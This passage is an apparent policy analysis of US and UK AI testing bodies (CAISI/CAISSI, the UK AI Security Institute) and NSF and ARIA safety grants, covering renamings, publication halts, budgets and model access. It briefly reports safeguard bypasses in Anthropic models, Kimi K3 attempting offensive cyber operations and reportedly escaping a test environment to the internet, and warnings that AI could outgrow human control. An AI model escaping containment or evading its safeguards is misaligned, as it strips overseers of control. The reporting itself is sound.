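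The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who controls the work. They presented the June order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both explanations can be true. A detailed account of how a model breaks into systems could help an attacker, which is a sound reason to hold back particular findings. It is a weaker reason to hold back every report until a new scheme is in place. A pause of that kind looks more like one office waiting for another to settle who is in charge.

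Events later in June showed what the public could still learn about CAISI's work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could trick Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, into ignoring their safeguards. The next night the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took the models offline. Unnamed officials complained in Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, although the order only set up a voluntary scheme. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the episode chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

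Commerce, CAISI's parent department, imposed the controls and lifted them after about two weeks. By then CAISI had tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards, and Mitchell quotes the company as saying that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public therefore heard CAISI's conclusion from the company whose product it had tested. The episode could also have damaged CAISI's standing with developers, since Commerce invites them to hand over unreleased models voluntarily and had just forced a model off the market. Anthropic's willingness to go through the tests suggests that the damage was limited, at least in that case.

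### What CAISI still published

The halt was not complete, as CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. According to CAISI (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Its general abilities were close to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December, and in cyber tasks it matched an Anthropic model from February.

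Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint study of Kimi K3, a new model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Both reports dealt with cyber abilities, the subject that had supposedly made publication dangerous. One difference is that Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3, so attackers could learn little from a report that they could not find out for themselves. But the developers' nationality also fits the pattern. The administration wanted to warn people off Chinese models, and had called for published evaluations of them in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

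Even that work shrank, according to reports cited in Khanna's letter, which say CAISI's latest evaluations left out findings on propaganda and censorship that the plan had specifically requested. There appears to be no public rule on what the centre may release. Judging by the record, it could publish technical assessments of Chinese models until at least July, while reports on American models had stopped.

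The new testing scheme was also kept secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had completed its voluntary framework in August but had not released it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But around the end of October the National Cyber Director's office declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders could not check what role, if any, the framework gave the centre.

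### Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump had ordered. It collects and checks reports of software flaws, many of which companies now find with AI, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute the fixes. According to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it, and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University helped build the system for receiving reports. Officials planned to use Mythos and other commercial models to look for flaws.

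The White House (2026) named the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War as the government's participants, but not Commerce or CAISI. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* also noted the omission and interpreted it as a sign that responsibility for AI was scattered across the government.

CAISI's absence seems to reflect Commerce's weak position in the administration's cyber policy more than any judgement on CAISI's work. The June order had given Commerce no part in the clearinghouse, even though the department's standards agency, NIST, has for many years run the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of known software flaws. Fixing other people's software was never CAISI's job, but it had tested how well models find and exploit flaws, which is the ability that Gold Eagle depends on.

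### Fall's resignation and the questions from Congress

Fall resigned in July after three months. Commerce confirmed the resignation to Axios on 20 July, and a spokesperson told Mitchell that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee CAISI and also serve as its acting director.

No official gave a reason on the record. Bennet writes that an unnamed official told reporters everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Commerce's April announcement, however, presented Fall as the next director and did not mention an interim role. Khanna's letter refers to public reporting that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The evidence does not settle which account is right.

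Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and Raman was already looking at candidates, but the post was still vacant in early November. An acting head who also runs an agency of some 3,400 people has little time for a small testing unit and is less likely to fight for it. CAISI had no leader of its own while the White House, the Treasury and the NSA were working out the new testing scheme.

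The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, had written a letter on 30 June, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked that CAISI be able to work alongside it and publish as much as possible. His argument was mainly about competition. He wrote that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but not to Lutnick, who was formally responsible for CAISI.

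Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and asked for answers by 1 September. He wanted the specific justification for removing each director, deleting the page on the testing agreements and blocking the reports. He also asked how Commerce would measure the dangers of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director, and whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda. The questions had some urgency because a researcher had reported that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. But as a member of the minority party, Khanna could not compel the department to answer.

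### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under three years.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The government now uses the word for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre studies only such systems. The name changed because of a government-wide rule about vocabulary. Lutnick changed the centre's duties when he renamed it in 2025, but this time NIST kept the same six duties and swapped the abbreviation.

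The order's other consequences may matter more. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. Clayton also became the administration's AI "czar", responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead.

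Trump had also asked the leading companies in September to join a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check whether they do. CAISSI already tests those companies' models and would be an obvious candidate.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the account, which did not name the officials. According to an unnamed senior Commerce official, Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. An unnamed White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders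 closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

If the Commerce official is right, the White House had been helping to run the centre since about April, the month Burns lost his post. That would explain why Cairncross could order a halt to publication in June, and why Budd wrote to him and Kratsios. It would also mean the October plan mostly extended an existing arrangement.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

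Formally, CAISSI remained part of NIST. An Associated Press article calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but also notes that the head of its parent institute is its acting director. In May NIST described the centre as its own, and in July Commerce confirmed that NIST's director oversaw it. No public order has moved it since. NIST still employed the staff and held the budget, but White House offices increasingly directed the work. Britain also moved its institute to the centre of government in 2026, but did so by transferring it to the Cabinet Office.

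Critics of the American arrangement fear that the White House will politicise judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy in the public's interest. Informal reporting lines increase the danger because they leave no published instruction for Congress or a court to examine.

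The record strongly supports the critics' fear of muted findings. Cairncross was among the officials who stopped the reports, and his office withheld the documents on the testing framework, though no account so far describes an official changing a finding. There is less evidence that the administration did this for the industry's sake. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the halt, and later urged policymakers to give it more money and support. The administration had also shown with Anthropic that it was willing to take a leading company's products off the market. Security concerns and rivalry between offices explain the silence better than deference to the companies.

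Supporters expect the move to give the centre more prominence, better coordination and perhaps more money. The coordination argument has some force, because in June the White House gave cyber testing to three other agencies and left CAISI out of the text, and officials later complained of duplicated work. A centre whose leaders sit with Kratsios and Cairncross would be harder to overlook. It could also bring technical evidence to decisions such as the export controls on Anthropic, which officials settled on within about a day of Jassy's call.

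### The budget

The centre's supporters are furthest from their goal on funding. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, although most of the companies that build the strongest models are American. The centre had agreements with two developers in 2024 and with five by May 2026, while inflation reduced the value of its flat funding.

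The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with some of their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The comparison may be a little unfair, since companies choose what to include and some of CAISI's findings may be secret. In Transformer's view, the British institute also had more influence across its own government, through partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

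Kratsios told a House hearing in 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", because it must compete with private employers for the few people able to test these models. He wanted experts to come into government for limited tours of duty. At the same hearing Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to write the centre into law, said it needed closer to $100 million a year. The bill provides $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte had proposed raising that to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

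As the president's science adviser, Kratsios can press for a larger budget request, and his interest in the centre makes one more likely, but Congress would still have to grant the money. Closeness to a president may also protect the centre only temporarily. In Boin and colleagues' New Deal cases, it became a handicap after a little over four years. Kratsios and Cairncross are both Trump appointees, and a new president will take office in January 2029.

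## The UK AI Security Institute: renamed in 2025, moved in 2026

The British institute started with more than ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and ministers set it up without an act of Parliament. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, with an outside chair who reported directly to the prime minister. The new taskforce's staff worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February.

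The taskforce's original job was to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, which was at least as much industrial policy as safety research. Its focus changed after June, when Sunak appointed as its chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about the race to build ever more powerful AI. Hogarth concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models and hired researchers to test them. He wrote that DSIT had employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. By September the group had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to maintain its annual funding until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much.

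### Legal status, hiring and pay

The institute was a directorate of DSIT, an internal division led by a senior civil servant, the director. A directorate has no legal existence of its own. Its staff are the department's civil servants, the department signs its contracts, and its money comes out of what Parliament votes for the department. No act lists the institute's duties, so a minister can change its name or mandate with an announcement, and a prime minister can transfer it in a machinery-of-government change.

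By law, the civil service must normally appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission enforces that rule and can allow exceptions. In January 2026 it published an account of urgent and specialist recruitment for a government priority. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites that account as evidence that the institute has brought top technical talent into government.

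The institute also supplemented civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance". Its job advertisements offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, the base salary was just under £69,000 and the allowance made up the rest. The institute still paid less than the AI companies did. A directorate has no pay scale of its own, so the allowance depended on the parent department's continued agreement.

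### The law that did not come

For a time ministers planned to give the institute a firmer legal footing. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

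Ministers then postponed the bill several times. In early 2025 the press reported that they did not want to diverge from the Trump administration, and later that year they discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright. There was still no such law in November 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute had no power to compel a company to share a model and relied on the companies' goodwill.

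The bill would have made testing compulsory, which would have protected the institute's access to models whichever department it belonged to. It would also have given the institute arm's-length status, making it harder for ministers to change its mandate by announcement. Without the bill, the government could rename the institute in 2025 and move it in 2026 with very little formality.

### From "safety" to "security"

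Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that scrutinised DSIT, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better described work on serious risks, such as using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other DSIT programmes were handling. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are fit to use.

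Along with its new name, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also stressed the institute's ties to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The institute was to test models from any country, whether or not their developers let the public download them.

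Critics, including the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of large technology companies, saw the change as a retreat. They feared that an institute so close to the defence and intelligence agencies would neglect the harm AI was already doing to ordinary people. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's remit. Some observers also suspected that ministers wanted to please the US government. Kyle's statement to Parliament, which praised American companies for leading the way on security risks, gives that suspicion a little support, but no document shows that this was the motive.

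Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, argued that little had changed, describing the listed risks as "the priorities they have always focussed on". That was an overstatement, because one of the case studies of early tests that the institute published in February 2024 was about biased answers from language models. The government did drop some of the institute's work, though only a small part of it.

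The critics had a weaker case if they meant that the institute would stop studying how to keep AI under control. In his letter, Kyle kept that subject in the remit and cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Within three weeks of the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million fund for outside research on subjects including control and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for outside researchers. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and ARIA, another British public funder.

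The institute's research also went beyond weapons and crime. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute, published an experiment in *Science* with nearly 77,000 British participants and 19 language models. They measured how much a conversation with a model changed people's political opinions, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This work is close to the study of disinformation, which critics might have expected the institute to drop.

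The critics were therefore right about bias and discrimination. Kyle's assurance that other parts of DSIT would cover those subjects depended on the department's survival, but DSIT lasted less than another 18 months. The government's fact sheet on its break-up does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance.

### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, a fellow Labour politician, as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Burnham's early priorities were the cost of living, social care and transferring power to England's regions. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presented the break-up as part of a wider plan to "rewire the state" around economic growth, with a stronger centre and a second prime ministerial headquarters in Manchester. None of the reasons it gave concerned AI safety or the institute's performance.

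Responsibility for AI ended up in several places. The table combines the fact sheet with a September letter from three ministers, which Koopman (2026) describes in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

| Function | Home after the break-up |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| The government's overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce in the same office, with Lord Vallance as chair |
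| Use of AI across the civil service | Cabinet Office |
| AI investment and infrastructure, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Cyber security policy, online safety, telecoms and digital government | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI Economics Institute | Shared between the prime minister's office and the Treasury |

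The Cabinet Office said it moved the institute, along with AI strategy and public sector adoption, to speed up the use of AI in public services. That purpose has little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities.

### Objections and the government's answer

Dunlop made the fullest case against the break-up in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. She argued that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, pay alignment and lost productivity, and that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation. She thought DSIT's great advantage was that it could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would now work across two departments, neither of which ran the Government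 Digital Service. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its adoption, because the digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

Peers raised similar worries in an urgent question in the House of Lords. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported that the question put ministers under pressure to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science. Onwurah warned that the departments taking over DSIT's subjects might lack the capacity to give them enough attention, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026).

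The government answered that technology should not be a separate subject. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (James Ball, 2026) quotes Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, as saying that technology and innovation are the foundation of industry, culture and public services. On this view, the departments that run those things should hold the responsibility. DSIT's record gave ministers some support. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among the department's problems.

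The answer is weakest on AI, where the government both spread out responsibility and centralised it. But most of Dunlop's objections concern the use of AI in public services and the coordination of digital policy. The institute needs less from other parts of government than the digital service does, because it doesn't have to persuade other departments to change how they work. It needs money, technical staff, contacts in the security agencies and access to models. The most likely harm to the institute from the move was disruption.

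A consultant who works with the UK government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that in early August Onwurah was still complaining that ministers had not confirmed which teams would go where. Ministers set out the division in a letter, which the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) dates to 8 September. In the letter, they admitted that they had not yet decided where a "small number of policy areas" would go, and some staff still did not know where they would work.

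The government had announced the institute's destination in July, so it was not among the parts still without one. But on 30 November its website still described it as part of DSIT.

### What the move has changed

The institute's leadership changed soon after the transfer, apparently for unrelated reasons. Jade Leung had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce. By the autumn, the institute's two directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Leung's double role had given the institute a direct route to the prime minister while it belonged to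 DSIT, so the move strengthened an existing connection.

Parliamentary scrutiny became less clear. Onwurah's committee, to which Kyle had explained the renaming, lost the department it scrutinised. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the committee's official remit had shrunk to the Government Office for Science. MPs can still question the prime minister about the institute, as they did in November, but he appears before them only a few times a year and answers for the whole government.

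In October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period the money covers. If the Treasury spread it over three years, it would add £40 million a year. That would be a large increase, since the Associated Press's comparison with the US centre implies that the institute's annual budget was already about $80 million, or roughly £60 million. The institute's move may not explain the increase, because the same package had £165 million for biosecurity and more for cyber defence, and ministers were alarmed about AI in general.

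That package also tied the government more closely to companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The Cabinet Office, the institute's parent, now leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. DSIT had similar ambitions, and on the day of the 2025 renaming it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The conflict between promoting a technology and testing it therefore predates the move, which put both jobs nearer to the prime minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that the institute should not lead the adoption of AI in the public sector, because doing so could overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset.

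The clearest sign of the institute's influence came on 29 November, when its two directors wrote to Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain, but believed AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

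Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and had the institute publish it that afternoon. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and promised to seek an agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

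An institute that had given up on safety is unlikely to have written that letter. Burnham wanted this message heard, but in the United States a White House office had stopped the centre's reports five months earlier. Being close to a head of government can therefore help a testing body publicize its findings or lead to their suppression. The institute's independence will face a harder test when its findings embarrass the prime minister or a company he is courting, and as a directorate it has no legal right to publish against his wishes.

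### Access to models

After the move, the institute's main weakness was still that developers choose whether to let it test their models before release. In late 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI let it examine new models jointly with the American institute, and such tests became a routine part of its work. It has since found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, including the American one, use its open-source testing software, Inspect.

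In September 2026 the White House interrupted that access. Politico reported on 24 September that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before other countries saw the models.

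By then, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and de Zoete acknowledged the lack of access. Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

The White House reversed its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's 11 October report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back a model before the first report appeared.

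Moving the institute could do little about this. Burnham's office was already its parent, and he had met Trump at the United Nations two days before Politico's story. A British law would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse the request, though a company facing contradictory demands from London and Washington might still have obeyed Washington. At the end of November Burnham was still asking developers to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Ministers planned to make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, under a bill already before Parliament, but they announced no equivalent duty to submit AI models for testing.

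### Why the institute outlived its parent

The institute survived partly because Burnham moved DSIT's functions to other departments, as governments usually do when they abolish one. Science went to the business department and digital policy to the culture department. Dunlop describes this as mostly a return to the arrangement before 2023. The institute had developed inside DSIT and had no earlier department to return to, so the government had to choose a new place for it.

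Sharing out an abolished department's functions does not protect a programme the prime minister dislikes. In the same week, Burnham scrapped the government's digital identity scheme, which he had opposed before taking office, and redirected its funds towards a tax cut on electricity bills. Policy on digital identity had belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that received the institute. The scheme ended despite its place at the centre of government, while the institute survived the abolition of its department, and the prime minister's opinion of each explains the difference better than its location does.

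Burnham called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). By then the institute had worked under three prime ministers from two parties. It cost little by government standards, and no large group of voters objected to it. It had also given Britain a role in international AI policy that the country's own AI companies could not have provided, which mattered to a prime minister about to lead the G20.

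The 2025 renaming may have helped the institute by giving it allies in the Home Office and the security agencies, but there is little evidence for this. Burnham praised the institute while talking about human control of AI, a subject it had kept through the renaming. The transfer was simple because the institute has no statute, but a prime minister with a lower opinion of it could close it just as easily.

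## AI safety grants inside research funders: NSF, ARIA, DARPA and IARPA

A research funder supports projects at universities, non-profits or companies for a fixed term, usually between one and five years. The researchers work outside the funder, which gives them some protection that an institute's staff lack. A hiring freeze at the funder doesn't cost them their jobs, and no minister can reassign them. But a funder's programme has an end date from the start, so officials who want to end it can let it lapse without the public decision needed to close or rename an institute.

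### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

Congress founded the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, but no law created its AI safety programme. NSF's computing directorate opened the programme in February 2023, eight months before the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), asked researchers for rigorous evidence that systems containing machine learning, such as self-driving cars or medical tools, would stay safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen. The failures it listed included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment. NSF excluded work on defending systems against attackers.

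The programme had $20 million, half for fiscal 2023 and half for fiscal 2024, and NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. Smaller grants were worth up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of its grants. As part of its work on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned total.

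NSF made 11 awards in the first round, worth $10.9 million. In December 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported two of them, both at the University of Pennsylvania. NSF announced the full list in June 2024 (Cooper, 2024). Most of the projects that NSF described concerned robots, vehicles or power systems. For example, a team at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then use them to improve the software. Two projects dealt directly with generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois.

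After a second round of grants in 2024, grant holders met other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* by Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), argued that safety is a good subject for public funding because companies give it a lower priority, since it is hard to make money from. But NSF had planned the programme only for fiscal 2023 and 2024, and it held no further rounds. The money for new awards had therefore run out before the Trump administration began cancelling NSF grants.

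### The 2025 terminations

NSF announced new priorities on 18 April 2025 and started cancelling grants that did not fit them. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that it had ended more than 400 within days. One cancelled grant funded research on AI literacy by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. She had thought the grant was "totally safe". NSF gave her no official explanation, but she suspected that the word "misinformation" in the grant's summary was a factor.

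By late May, NSF had terminated more than 1,700 grants, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) from AERA, the American Educational Research Association. About 800 were in science education and nearly 300 in the social sciences, so the computing directorate was not the main target. The official count is slightly too high as a measure of lost research, because Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks the cancellations, found more than 90 grants on NSF's list that had already reached their end dates.

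FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reported that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had initiated some of the NSF terminations and that the White House had also flagged awards to cut. People outside the review system overruled the scientific reviewers who had recommended these grants.

A grant also exposes its holder to trouble at a second institution, the university. In spring 2025 the administration froze $2.2 billion of Harvard's federal grants during a dispute with the university. Nearly 200 of the NSF terminations were part of a blanket cancellation at Harvard. The university held one of the safety programme's first-round awards, though it is unconfirmed whether that award was cancelled. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025) describes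 laboratories closing and biological specimens dying before the money returned. In summer 2025 NSF also suspended about 300 grants at UCLA, until a federal judge ordered it to restore them.

At least part of the safety programme survived these upheavals. GrantEngine, a grant-search service, lists an NSF award, made under the Open Philanthropy partnership, that funds safety tests on small self-driving vehicles and runs until July 2027. The largest second-round grants could last until 2028. No one has published a full count of the programme's surviving awards.

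### NSF's budget in 2026

A successor programme would have to compete for money in a much weaker agency. Trump asked Congress for $4 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, about 54% less than the $8.75 billion it received for 2026. Congress largely rejected a similar cut he proposed the year before, according to *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for $7 billion, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). That would still be 20% less than NSF received for 2026.

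An agency might not spend its appropriation as Congress intended. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF had withheld about a fifth of its main research budget over the previous year.

NSF has also moved money between its own directorates. Widder (2026), in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, calculated that the research account was just under $7.2 billion in both fiscal 2024 and 2026, but that the six older research directorates, including computing, had lost 16%. A newer directorate for technology and partnerships gained 46%, which accounts for about a third of what the others lost. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell further.

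In another paper, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Widder concludes that NSF's standing in the executive branch collapsed while the appropriations committees kept defending it. He has spent his career advocating for NSF, but the budget record supports his conclusion. The administration also removed the National Science Board, which had approved the criteria for judging NSF proposals. FABBS reports in *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) that the House bill nevertheless raised the board's budget by $50,000.

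NSF also planned to change its grantmaking rules to match a proposal that OMB, the president's budget office, had released in May 2026. Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF dropped the plan in November for the time being. *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), from the American Institute of Physics, explains that the block on OMB's rule rests on a continuing resolution, a temporary spending law, so Congress would have to renew the block for it to last. Meanwhile, Garisto (2026) reported in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that NSF seemed to be limiting money to certain universities for unclear reasons.

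### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was a response to this kind of instability. Boris Johnson's government modelled it on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and wanted it to back projects that were likely to fail but valuable if they worked. The act creating it received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk put its starting budget at £800 million or more over four years.

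ARIA gave £59 million to Safeguarded AI. ARIA (2025) described the project's aim as building "gatekeeper" AI that could identify and reduce the risks of other AI systems. For an AI that helps run a power grid, for example, researchers first write a mathematical model of the grid and state which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI then proposes a way of running the grid, together with a proof that it avoids those outcomes in the model. A small, trusted program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. If the model is inaccurate, the guarantee may not hold for the real grid.

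ARIA (2024) divided the work into three technical areas and opened the first with a £3.5 million call for projects. The first area would build the mathematical tools, the second would develop AI able to use them, and the third would apply both to real problems. In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the main phase of the second area. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists that phase at £18 million for a single team, about 30% of the whole programme.

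ARIA cancelled that phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the skills he had planned to fund would probably appear anyway. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the bidders. One of them, the chief technology officer, suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

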